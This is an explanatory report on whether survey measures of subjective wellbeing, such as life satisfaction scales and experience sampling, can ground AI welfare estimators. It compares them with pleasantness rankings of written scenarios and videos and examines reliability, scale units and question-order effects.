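# Can the science of subjective wellbeing ground machine estimates of human welfare?

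## What a welfare estimator needs from a measure of wellbeing

A welfare estimator is a model that takes a description of a situation or an action and returns a number for how well off it leaves the people affected. A planning AI system could use these numbers to compare how its options would affect people. Most welfare estimators so far have learned from pleasantness judgments, in which raters say which of two described scenarios would be more pleasant for the person in it. Psychologists and economists instead ask people how they feel or how their lives are going, and call the answers subjective wellbeing. Those answers might ground an estimator better than raters' judgments do, or they might introduce errors of their own. This report is about human welfare only. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) assesses the separate literature on whether language models themselves have good or bad states.

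Suppose an AI system manages staffing for a catering firm that has just lost a contract. It can let one cook go, or keep her by accepting a late job that takes up a colleague's free evening. To choose on grounds of welfare, it needs to measure both effects in the same unit. Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* reproduces a table by the economist Andrew Clark and colleagues in which unemployed people's life satisfaction is 0.70 points lower than employed people's on a scale from 0 to 10, with other circumstances held equal. If the colleague feels two points worse for four hours, that averages to about 0.0009 points over the 8,760 hours of a year, so about 770 such evenings would equal one year of unemployment.

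That sum has two weaknesses. It treats a point of life satisfaction and a point of momentary feeling as the same thing, which they may well not be. It also counts only the effect on the cook, although the same table lists a further 2.00 points for the total effect of one person's unemployment on other people. With only one evening at stake, losing the job is worse at any plausible exchange rate, so these weaknesses matter little. They start to matter when the system weighs a job against a thousand evenings, or an evening against a one-in-a-thousand risk to a job.

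Philosophers used to choose such numbers themselves. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2008), in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures, give a massage an intensity of 8 out of 10, a number nobody measured, and combine it with the massage's duration and probability. A welfare estimator takes over the step of assigning that number, so its builders need a source for it. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used rankings of written scenarios. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) used rankings of nearly 27,000 videos, from which a model can predict a continuous wellbeing score. The second paper notes that earlier work by Hendrycks, a co-author of both papers, and others had already used text-based scores to steer artificial agents. It discourages using its own annotations in deployed systems, because the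 raters may not represent other cultures.

### Three jobs for outside data

A developer could use wellbeing data as training labels by pairing descriptions of situations with the wellbeing that people in those situations reported, then fitting the estimator to reproduce the reports. Training requires many varied examples, which are easier to get from rankings because a worker can invent and rank scenarios about anything. Surveys cover a narrower range of situations, even when they have many respondents. The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) recommends at least 2,000 respondents and ideally 5,000 or more. A survey of that size gives a good average for the unemployed or the widowed, but very little information about minor events such as missing a train.

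Anchoring takes far less data. A ranking doesn't determine the zero or the unit of a score. If a model gives each situation a score s, then a·s + b puts the situations in the same order for any positive a and any b. Two measured wellbeing effects can serve as anchors and determine both constants, if the conversion is linear. Suppose an estimator scores unemployment at −4.0 and a physical illness at −1.6. Clark and colleagues' table has these at −0.70 and −0.22 points of life satisfaction. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, so a score of −0.5 now means "no change". A third measured effect can test whether the conversion is linear. The table has separation from a partner at −0.74, so the estimator should score it at −4.2.

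Anchoring cannot correct a wrong ordering of events, though. In the same table, widowhood lowers the score by 0.48 points, less than unemployment does. Raters reading one-line scenarios might well rate the death of a spouse as far worse than the loss of a job. If an estimator learned from those ratings, no positive value of a would fit its estimates to the survey figures. The raters could be mistaken, or the survey figure could be low because it includes people who were widowed many years ago. Someone has to find out which is true before using either number.

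The third job is validation, which means testing the estimator on data that was not used to build it. Testing a model on new pleasantness judgments shows how well it predicts raters, including their mistakes. Reported wellbeing provides an independent check, but only if the findings used for the test were not also used to build the estimator. If the unemployment figure was used to set the unit, for example, agreement on unemployment is not evidence that the estimator is accurate. Validation can work with a few dozen well-measured effects, but it needs higher-quality measurements than the other jobs do, because an error in a measured effect would look like an error in the model.

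### Experienced, remembered, predicted and decision utility

Different kinds of wellbeing data can disagree about the same event, so a developer has to know what each kind records. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) supplied the standard terms. Decision utility is the utility of an option as modern economists infer it from people's choices. Experienced utility is pleasure and pain themselves, which is what Bentham meant by utility. The paper gives the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally willing to use either toaster. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

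People can report how they feel at a given moment, judge a whole episode afterwards, or predict how something will feel. Kahneman and colleagues call these instant, remembered and predicted utility. Remembered utility can differ from instant utility even in people with ordinary memories. In an experiment they describe, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and, in another trial, did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, yet 69 percent chose it when asked which they would rather repeat. Of the 21 people whose pain had clearly eased towards the end, 17 chose the longer trial.

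Their explanation is that people remember roughly an average of the worst moment and the last one, and lose track of duration. Colonoscopy patients' later ratings of the procedure showed the same pattern, correlating at 0.67 with the average of peak and final pain and at only 0.03 with how long it had lasted. These were short, unpleasant episodes that people sat through passively, and the authors warn against assuming that the exact pattern holds in other situations. Still, an estimator trained on remembered experience may learn that adding mild pain to severe pain is an improvement.

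Kahneman and colleagues derive a way to combine moments of feeling into one total for a whole episode. They assume that a neutral stretch adds nothing to the total, that raising the feeling at any moment never lowers the total, and that replacing one part of an episode with a better part always improves the whole. It follows that episodes rank by the integral over time of v(u(t)), where u(t) is the feeling at time t and v is a non-decreasing function with v(0) = 0. If equal steps of reported feeling are equal in size, v drops out and the total is the area under the curve. The order of the moments makes no difference, so a day that starts badly and ends well has the same total as that day in reverse. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems both with this neutrality about time and with the assumption that each stretch counts independently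 of the rest. Kahneman and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where a separate value judgment has made feelings the relevant standard, and theories of welfare differ on how often that is so.

Judging how pleasant a written scenario would be is closest to predicted utility, except that the rater predicts the feelings of a fictional person instead of their own. People do not predict even their own feelings especially well. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, participants failed to foresee how their taste for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of repetition. The OECD guidelines rule out answering on another person's behalf, even for someone in the same household. That may be too strict for observers in general. In the colonoscopy research, an observer in the room estimated the discomfort of 53 patients minute by minute, and the peak-and-end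 average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with what the patients said afterwards. But that observer could watch the patient's face, while a rater has only a sentence or two of text.

Experience sampling records instant utility by prompting people at random moments to say how they feel right then. Day reconstruction has people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each, so it relies on their memory of that day. Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the measurement of subjective well-being*, hold that such reports are more accurate the closer they come to the experience. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually from 0 to 10. It is also retrospective, but broader than the memory of an episode. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* sets out three ways people might arrive at this rating, none of which involves summing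 their feelings from moment to moment: they could add up how the parts of their life are going, go by whatever comes to mind, or retrieve a verdict they already hold.

Finally, choices reveal decision utility, which plenty of current work on AI still calls welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for example, fits a utility function to each person's choices in problems such as kidney allocation and calculates welfare from the fitted functions, without using any reports of how people feel. This can be reasonable if the aim is to respect what people want, but it does not measure how well their lives are going.

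Statistical offices sort wellbeing questions by subject. Evaluative measures ask people for a considered judgment of their life or some part of it. Affective measures ask about feelings, usually over a short and recent period. Eudaimonic measures ask about purpose, meaning and whether one is living well. Eudaimonic measures are the least settled, and Abdallah and Mahoney were still proposing working definitions in 2024 in *Measuring eudaimonic components of subjective well-being*. The practical candidates for an estimator are evaluative and affective measures.

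### Reliability, validity and scales

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences rather than noise. Validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. The Happier Lives Institute gives the example of bathroom scales, which are unreliable if they show a random number each time. Scales that work properly are reliable, but they are not a valid measure of height.

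Researchers check reliability by asking the same people the same question twice. For single questions about life as a whole, answers given up to two weeks apart correlate at about 0.5 to 0.7, and questions about feelings give similar correlations. At a correlation of 0.6, 40% of the variation in answers is noise. Krueger and David Schkade concluded that these correlations are lower than those for income or education but probably high enough for much research, especially research that compares group averages.

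Averages have limits too, because detecting small effects takes very large samples. If answers on the 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of two points, then separating two groups by two standard errors takes 32/d² people in each, where d is the gap between their averages. That is about 65 people per group for the 0.70-point effect of unemployment, and about 38 million for the 0.0009-point effect of a spoiled evening in the catering example. No life satisfaction survey will ever be large enough to measure the effect of the colleague's spoiled evening, so that number has to come from asking about the evening itself.

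Validity is harder to establish because nobody can compare a report of satisfaction with the satisfaction itself, so researchers look for indirect signs. People who report high wellbeing smile more, their friends rate them as happier, and low life satisfaction predicted suicide 20 years later in a Finnish study. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* judges the record of these measures to be generally quite good, though questions remain about how people form their answers. Pleasantness judgments look reliable because developers discard the pairs on which raters disagree, but this does not make the judgments more valid. If most raters share a wrong idea of what an event is like, they will agree and the estimator will learn their error.

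An ordinal scale ranks things, and a cardinal scale also measures how far apart they are. The ordinal fact that losing a job is worse than losing an evening is enough to choose between one job and one evening. To weigh the job against a thousand evenings, the system needs a cardinal measure of how many times worse losing the job is. Some useful measures avoid this problem. Kahneman and Krueger's U-index, the proportion of time that people spend in an unpleasant state, requires only that they can tell unpleasant from pleasant. However, it ignores how unpleasant the state is, so it counts an hour in a dull meeting the same as an hour with a kidney stone.

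The OECD recommends numbered scales from 0 to 10 partly because they encourage people to treat the steps as equal. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, object that a step from 6 to 7 may still mean different things for different people, and that even steps which feel equal need not count equally. They had 300 people in the UK choose between gambles whose outcomes were lives described to them, and most gave more weight to a step near the bottom of the scale than to a step of the same size near the top.

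That finding mixes a question of fact with a question of value, and an estimator's builder should keep the two separate. The Happier Lives Institute illustrates the difference with two oddly shaped jars. Which jar holds more water is a matter of fact, even when people can only guess, but whether holding more water makes a jar better is a matter of value. In the cook's case, how much worse she would feel without her job is a question of fact. How much extra her loss should count because she was already badly off is a question of value, which can't be answered with wellbeing surveys.

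On the factual side, a welfare estimator needs evidence about which source of data comes closer to what happens to people, for which kinds of event, and how much time and effort each source takes. A life satisfaction question takes about 30 seconds to answer and a day reconstruction about 40 minutes, while a rater can compare two scenarios without anyone living through either. The kind of event matters at least as much. Surveys can capture unemployment because it is common and lasts long enough, but measuring a lost evening requires reports from that evening. For events that have never happened to anyone, only predictions are available.

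## How rankings of written scenarios become a welfare score

The best-known set of pleasantness judgments comes from one of five tasks in ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues built to test what language models know about morality. The task is named after utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much wellbeing as possible. Its developers used pleasantness as a stand-in for wellbeing because, they argued, pleasure and pain influence wellbeing especially strongly. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, object that only one form of utilitarianism, hedonism, treats pleasure and pain as all that matters.

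### From ranked pairs to a score

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, wrote short scenarios and ranked them from most to least pleasant for the person in them. They had to judge as a typical person from the US would. Many scenarios differ by only a few words from the one they are paired with. For example, eating an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a laundry detergent capsule that turns out to be sour, and learning on your birthday that you have cancer ranks above learning it at your wedding.

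Seven other workers then re-ranked each pair, and the developers kept it if a majority agreed with the original order. This filter is loose, because agreement from four out of seven workers was enough, while three of the other ETHICS tasks required four out of five. If all seven workers had chosen at random, about half of the pairs would still have passed. A pair that passed by four votes to three also has the same label as one that passed unanimously.

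Of the roughly 23,000 pairs that remained, about 13,700 are for training, and the rest form an ordinary test set and a hard one. To build the hard set, the developers repeatedly trained two small models and picked out the pairs these models got most badly wrong. This keeps pairs that a model can solve by spotting a giveaway word out of the hard set, but it probably also collects mislabeled pairs.

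The model that learns from these pairs reads each scenario separately and returns one number, U. If s1 is the more pleasant scenario of a pair and s2 the less pleasant one, the training loss is

−log σ(U(s1) − U(s2)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 in the right direction reduces the loss to 0.05, and the same gap in the wrong direction raises it to 3.05. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs it has in the wrong order, and hardly at all on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide gap.

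Hendrycks and colleagues decided against asking workers to rate each scenario on a numbered scale, because a coarse scale makes it hard to tell similarly good scenarios apart and because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary anyway.

### What the number means

Under this loss, σ of the gap is the model's probability that the first scenario ranks above the second, so the gap is the log-odds of that ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues published some scores from RoBERTa-large, a language model they trained on the pairs. "I won $100,000" scored 15.2 and "I won $101,101" scored 11.5. The gap of 3.7 gives odds of e^3.7, or about 40 to 1, that the smaller prize is more pleasant, which is a probability of 97.6%. A half-full cup scored 0.2 and a half-empty cup scored −1.7, which gives a probability of 87% that the half-full cup is better.

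A newer model might not make these mistakes, but the gap would mean the same thing. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, used the same loss to train models that score text by human preference. It also used the loss to calculate Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, for competing chatbots. A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance of winning, and one unit of U equals about 174 Elo points. A chess rating predicts how often one player will beat another, but it doesn't measure how much the winner enjoys the victory.

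In the same way, U measures how predictable a ranking is, which can differ a lot from how much is at stake. A perfect model would assign a probability close to 1 to $101,101 being ranked above $100,000, so the gap in U would be wide, even though the extra $1,101 would make little difference to the winner's life. If raters were evenly split on whether going blind or going deaf is worse, the gap would be close to zero, even if one does far more harm.

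The gaps between scores could indicate how much scenarios differ in pleasantness if raters perceived the pleasantness of every scenario with the same amount of random error. Raters would then disagree more often about scenarios that are closer together, and the log-odds of ranking one scenario above another would grow with the difference in pleasantness. Statisticians make a similar assumption when they use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results of contests into ratings. But the amount of error probably varies, because comparing two scenarios that differ by one word is much easier than comparing an illness with a bankruptcy.

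The training data also leaves out the vote counts needed to estimate such differences. A vote of four to three corresponds to log-odds of 0.29 and a vote of six to one to log-odds of 1.79, but the model is trained on the same label for both. If the model puts every training pair in the right order, doubling all its scores reduces the loss further. The size of the gaps therefore depends partly on when training stops, and two developers could train on the same pairs and end up with scores in different units.

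The zero is arbitrary too, and where it is set can change a decision when a planning system adds up scores. Suppose one option gives one person a score of 3 and another gives two people a score of 1 each. The first option wins 3 to 2. If every score is 5 points higher, the second wins 12 to 8. The system can avoid this by counting the same people under both options, but then it also needs a score for someone to whom nothing happens.

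Each score covers only the person in the scenario. RoBERTa-large gave 8.8 to saving 1,000 lives and 9.338 to saving a million. Such a small difference would be absurd if the scores measured total benefit, but it is plausible if they measure how pleased the rescuer would be. To compare the two options in the catering example, a system would have to describe and score the situation separately for the cook and for her colleague. Some of the model's scores make no sense on either reading, such as −10.9 for seeing one starving child and −7.8 for seeing lots of starving people.

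### How well models predict the rankings

The standard test measures how often a model puts a new pair of scenarios in the same order as the workers did. Guessing would score 50%. In 2020 the best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 81.9% on the ordinary test set and 67.4% on the hard one. A cruder method, which averaged the meanings of the words and ignored their order, scored 67.9% on the ordinary set but only 42.6% on the hard one. Evidently, many of the ordinary pairs can be ranked correctly just from which words appear.

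Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, tested how much of this ranking a language model learns without being trained on it. They converted the training scenarios into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and found the single direction along which these varied most. They used labels only to fit a simple classifier, which in effect learned which end of that direction was pleasant. With an OpenAI embedding model, this one direction ordered 73.9% of test pairs correctly. BERT-large, a 2018 language model, had reached 74.6% after training on the full set of labelled pairs. Using 300 directions raised the best result to 81.84%, about level with ALBERT-xxlarge.

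Workers had written all of these scenarios to differ in pleasantness, which makes the result less surprising. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dataset is itself a form of supervision. The 73.9% also came from one of the better combinations of model and prompt among the many they tried. Still, a good part of the information in the workers' rankings seems to be present already in how people write about events. This makes a welfare estimator easier to build, but it also makes agreement between models and raters weaker evidence about experience, because both could reflect the same conventional view of what an event is like.

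Later chatbots did better on some tests. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) asked GPT-4 which of two scenarios a normal American would prefer. GPT-4 agreed with the label on 88 of 100 hard pairs, though with so few pairs the margin of error is about six points either way. It saw both scenarios at once and picked one, so the test produced no scores that a planner could use. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), GPT-4 scored 1.1 percentage points below RoBERTa-large on the utilitarianism task, even with worked examples in its prompt.

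More recently, Takeshita and Rzepka built a Japanese dataset by similar methods (*JETHICS*, 2025), and GPT-4o matched the label on 93.4% of 1,000 sampled utilitarianism pairs. Yet the workers who checked the labels had agreed with each other only slightly. Their kappa was 0.18, compared with 0.61 for the dataset as a whole (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Takeshita and Rzepka think this is because the workers judged by their own ideas of wellbeing, and they argue that dropping the disputed pairs protected the quality of the rest. GPT-4o's score supports that argument, since no model could predict 93.4% of labels that were mostly noise. But GPT-4o was predicting the majority view on pairs with a clear majority, which is much easier than predicting how a particular person would feel.

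The English labels may also be wrong quite often. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random utilitarianism pairs. They disagreed with the workers on 19 and judged that 17 of the 100 needed more context. The sample was small, and philosophers have no special authority on what is pleasant. But once models agree with the workers more often than careful readers do, higher accuracy may just mean better imitation of the workers. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) still used the training pairs in *Where Paths Split* to locate the parts of language models involved in utilitarian reasoning.

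### Ranking videos instead of sentences

For Video to Valence, a dataset by Mazeika and colleagues, raters watched video clips before ranking them, which brings the rankings a step closer to experience. The clips are silent and last about 14 seconds on average. Nine people judged each pair, and the developers kept it only if at least eight agreed. If raters chose at random, about 4% of pairs would pass this filter, compared with half under the ETHICS filter. The developers trained video models with the same type of loss, and the best model put 86.7% of test pairs in the right order. On lists of three or four clips, it got the whole order right 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

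Watching a clip falls between imagining an event and living through it, because the viewer has real feelings but not those of the person on screen. Some clips came from Reddit forums such as HadToHurt and IdiotsInCars, where an accident that injures someone may be funny to watch. The instructions asked raters which clip other workers would find more pleasant, but also suggested that raters imagine being there themselves. A rater's answer could therefore reflect their own feelings, a guess about other raters, or an imagined experience. Asking everyone to guess the popular answer also makes raters more likely to agree.

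Mazeika and colleagues collected data that ETHICS lacks by asking workers from the same pool which of 27 emotions each clip made them feel, and how strongly. A simple statistical model that used all 27 emotions predicted 89.6% of the pleasantness rankings, while joy alone predicted only 51%. This suggests that the rankings track what viewers felt. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had not fitted the weight of each emotion to the rankings. It also covers only how people feel while watching a short video, which is very different from how they feel when they lose a job.

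### What the labels leave out

Neither dataset contains reports from people who experienced the events. A worker could rank two cancer diagnoses without ever having had cancer, so the accuracy of the labels depends on how well workers can imagine such events.

The labels also don't specify duration, and nothing in the training data settles whether a score is a total for the whole event or a measure of how bad each hour feels. The scenario about learning of a cancer diagnosis, for example, doesn't specify whether raters should judge the moment of hearing the news or the year of treatment that follows. Suppose an estimator scores losing a job at −8 and losing a free evening at −2, and that zero is neutral and the units are equal. If the scores are totals, losing the job is as bad as losing four free evenings. If they are hourly, and unemployment lasts a year while the evening lasts four hours,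 losing the job is as bad as losing 8,760 free evenings.

Mazeika and colleagues let their raters say whether they preferred a clip strongly or slightly, but the final label shows only which clip won, so information about strength is missing too. Even the full answers would not have provided a unit of wellbeing, since one rater's "strongly" may be another's "slightly", but they would have helped to separate large differences from small ones that everyone notices.

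Finally, the developers discarded the pairs that raters disagreed about most. Some of those pairs were probably just badly written, but others may have described things that some people enjoy and others hate, such as a week alone in a cabin. An estimator still returns a single score for that week, which hides how much the answer depends on the person. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because the test sets were filtered in a similar way. For the emotion reports, by contrast, Mazeika and colleagues kept an average of 13 responses per clip and trained their models to predict the whole spread of reactions.

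## Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives

For developers who want reports from people who have been unemployed or widowed, most of the available data comes from asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that by 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries included this question in a national household survey, and over 80% did so every year. The wording, the scale and the meaning of one point on that scale vary between surveys.

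### Four ways of asking

| Instrument | What people answer | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Whether they agree with five statements about their life | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Average of the five answers, or their sum (5 to 35) |
| Cantril ladder | Which step they stand on, if the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst | 0 to 10 | The step |
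| World Values Survey item | How satisfied they are, all things considered, with their life as a whole these days | 1 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied) | The number |
| UK Office for National Statistics questions | How satisfied they are with life nowadays, how worthwhile the things they do are, how happy they felt yesterday, how anxious they felt yesterday | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) | Four separate numbers |

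The psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published the Satisfaction With Life Scale in 1985. One of its five statements is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". The others are that the person's living conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with their life, that they have got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live their life over. The last two cover many years, so someone who lost her job a month ago might still agree with both.

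The ladder asks people to compare their life with the best and worst lives they think they could have, while the satisfaction questions don't specify a comparison. This difference may not matter much in practice. In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014) put several of these questions to about 4,000 members of an American survey panel. Answers to the ladder, Diener's five statements and the single satisfaction questions were correlated closely enough that one underlying factor could account for them. Answers to questions about yesterday's feelings followed a different pattern, even though two of those questions belong to the UK set.

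Differences in scale matter when a developer combines surveys. The World Values Survey scale runs from 1 to 10, so it has nine steps, while the UK scale runs from 0 to 10 and has ten. If the ends mean the same thing on both, a loss of 0.70 points on the UK scale corresponds to a loss of 0.63 on the World Values Survey scale. Adding up the answers to the four UK questions would be a worse mistake, because the questions cover different things and a high score for anxiety is bad.

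The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends asking "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" and taking answers from 0 to 10. If a survey has room for only one wellbeing question, the OECD recommends this one. If there is a little more room, it would add a question on whether people feel the things they do are worthwhile and another on how much pain they felt over the past week. The three questions together take about a minute.

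### What people do before they answer

Kapteyn and colleagues' panel members took about 12 seconds on average to answer the single satisfaction question. Nobody can review their job, marriage, health and finances in that time and decide how much each should count. Kapteyn and colleagues think people probably form the judgment only when someone asks for it. *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) describes the process as an unsystematic review of one's life whose result a passing mood can affect. The person then has to turn a general impression such as "pretty good" into a number.

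The OECD wants a more considered answer than that. It tells interviewers that the question is meant to obtain people's judgment of their lives and that it deliberately mentions no exact period, but interviewers can't make people think for longer.

A quick answer may still be informed. People can say at once whether they like their job, for example. They also seem willing to answer. McGuire, Dupret and Plant note in *To WELLBY or not to WELLBY?* that respondents rarely skip wellbeing questions and skip income questions far more often. This suggests that the question makes sense to people, though it doesn't show how accurate their answers are.

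### How much of an answer is noise

Krueger and Schkade gave 229 employed women in Texas the same questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. The women's answers about life satisfaction correlated at 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.67), while their reports of household income correlated at 0.96. Their answers about satisfaction with life at home (0.74) and with work (0.68) were steadier than those about life as a whole, perhaps because chance affects answers to narrower questions less. The life satisfaction question had only four possible answers, which may have made it less precise. Kapteyn and colleagues conclude that finer scales are more reliable.

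Some of the women's lives may have changed in those two weeks. But *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* describes a study that asked the question at the start and end of a one-hour interview, and the correlation between the two answers was still only 0.62. Very few lives change in an hour, so almost all of the disagreement must have come from the act of answering. Both answers correlated about equally well with the same people's answers from earlier years, at 0.40 to 0.50, so thinking about their lives for an hour hadn't noticeably improved the second one.

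Surveys that question the same people over many years let researchers separate the lasting parts of an answer from the rest. Using two national surveys, Lucas and Donnellan found in *How stable is happiness?* (2007) that 34–38% of the variation in answers came from differences between people that never changed, and another 29–34% from differences that changed slowly. The remaining third or so was specific to the occasion, and could be noise or a real change, such as a good month. In *Estimating the reliability of single-item life satisfaction measures* (2012), they tried to separate noise from real change using questions about satisfaction with parts of life. If a person's satisfaction with several of these rises at the same time as their life satisfaction, the improvement is probably real. This put reliability closer to 0.75.

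The part of a person's answers that never changes may reflect temperament, permanent circumstances or a habit of choosing high numbers. This is a problem for a welfare estimator because a description of someone's situation reveals little about temperament or such a habit. A developer can remove this part by looking at changes in the same person's answers, but this increases the noise. If answers have a standard deviation of two points and a reliability of 0.6, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in one answer and about 1.8 points in the difference between two. The latter is about two and a half times the 0.70-point effect of unemployment, so one person's answers before and after losing a job reveal very little about how the loss affected her. Across 1,000 people who lost their jobs, the standard deviation of the noise in the average change falls to about 0.06 points.

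### The ceiling on prediction

Noise also limits how well any model can predict individual answers. Suppose an answer y is the person's true level t plus some noise that is unrelated to t. The covariance of t and y is then simply the variance of t, and reliability r is var(t)/var(y). It follows that

corr(t, y) = var(t) / (sd(t) · sd(y)) = sd(t) / sd(y) = √r.

With a reliability of 0.6, even a model's perfect estimates of everyone's true life satisfaction would correlate at only about 0.77 with their answers. At a reliability of 0.75, the limit would be 0.87.

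A developer should judge test results against this ceiling. A model that correlates at 0.50 with single answers correlates at about 0.65 with the true levels, since 0.50/0.77 ≈ 0.65, and a model that reaches 0.70 is close to the ceiling. A correlation of 0.90 would be suspicious, because the test answers may have leaked into the training data or the model may have been given other answers from the same questionnaire. If a bad mood lowers someone's ratings of both her home and her life, a model given the first rating can predict some of the noise in the second.

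The ceiling is uncertain. Krueger and Schkade point out that the calculation assumes the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. If someone always answers a point too high, for example, that error passes for a real difference between people, and reliability looks higher than it is. Real changes in satisfaction between the two interviews make reliability look lower than it is. Two rounds of answers are not enough to tell how large either problem is.

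Asking more questions makes the measure more reliable. If k questions measure the same thing with independent errors, and each has reliability r, their average has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For five questions with a reliability of 0.6, that is 0.88. Studies in which people answer Diener's five statements twice, a month or two apart, usually find a reliability of about 0.8. It is probably lower because people answer all five in the same mood and the statements measure slightly different things. Even so, *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* found a correlation of 0.66 between total scores six years apart, higher than for any of the five statements alone.

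For many uses, an estimator only has to predict averages, such as the average effect of divorce. The ceiling hardly matters in these cases because random errors cancel out across a large sample. But a larger sample doesn't remove errors that push everyone's answers in the same direction.

### Weather, dates and politics

In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people who answered the telephone on a sunny day were more satisfied with their lives than people who answered on a rainy one. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because people then realized why they felt gloomy and allowed for it. A few years later, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the question about life came first, but correlated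 at 0.66 when the question about dating came first. Many psychologists concluded that people judge their lives on the spot from whatever is on their mind. A machine estimator trained on such judgments would partly reflect the weather and the order of the questions.

These studies were small, and larger ones have mostly found little or no effect. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared answers from more than a million Americans with the local weather on the day of the interview. According to Kapteyn and colleagues, they found no effect of the weather itself, and earlier results may have reflected differences in climate or season. Many Labs 2 (2018), a project that repeated published experiments in laboratories around the world, ran an experiment similar to the dating study with several thousand people. Relationship satisfaction was no more strongly related to life satisfaction when the relationship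 question came first. In the study that asked about life satisfaction at the start and end of an interview, the hour of questions in between had no major effect on the second answer.

Other researchers have estimated how much of the variation in answers comes from the situation at the time. Krueger and Schkade cite estimates of 4% to 25% for various measures of feelings and satisfaction in one study, and 12% to 34% in another. Even at the highest estimate, about two thirds of the variation comes from other causes.

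Question order can still greatly affect the results of a particular survey. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone found this in a daily Gallup poll of Americans that used the Cantril ladder. Gallup asked a random half of the sample about politics first, including whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Those people placed themselves more than half a rung lower on average than the rest, a difference nearly as large as the effect of unemployment. Much of the difference disappeared when Gallup inserted a question about people's own lives between the political questions and the ladder.

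This is hard to dismiss, because the sample was very large and Gallup assigned the order at random. It also fits with the failed replications better than it seems to. The Gallup question came immediately before the ladder and invited a gloomy answer about how things were going. People could easily carry that gloom over to the ladder, whereas an hour of mixed topics gives them no such cue.

This does more harm in some comparisons than in others. If everyone in a survey answers the same political question first, the employed and the unemployed will probably both score lower, and the gap between them should stay about the same unless one group is angrier about politics. But a developer who compares the unemployed in one survey with the employed in another could mistake the effect of the political question for the effect of having a job, if only one of the surveys asked that question first.

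The OECD now advises asking about life satisfaction near the start of a survey, right after neutral questions such as age, and never straight after questions about income, political beliefs, employment or discrimination. Where that isn't possible, a few sentences of introduction can mark the change of subject. The OECD also asks statistical offices to publish how they conducted the interviews, because people report higher wellbeing by telephone than face to face, and usually somewhat lower wellbeing online. A developer needs these details as well as the answers to tell whether two averages differ because of people's lives or because of the survey.

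### Whether the numbers predict what people do

In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald addressed the complaint that satisfaction scores are made-up numbers. They used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the UK and Australia over time. People who were less satisfied with their job, partner or home were more likely to leave later, and the chance of leaving rose by roughly the same amount with each step down the scale. A single satisfaction score was also more predictive than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person.

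The scores predict who will change jobs long afterwards, which they could hardly do if people chose them mainly because of the weather that day. They therefore contain information, but it is less clear that the information is about feelings. Someone who has already decided to leave her husband will probably give her marriage a low score, and the score then predicts the divorce because both follow from the decision. Such a score would be closer to decision utility than to experienced utility. The even rise in departures also doesn't prove that the steps of the scale are equal, since the chance of leaving need not rise in proportion to unhappiness.

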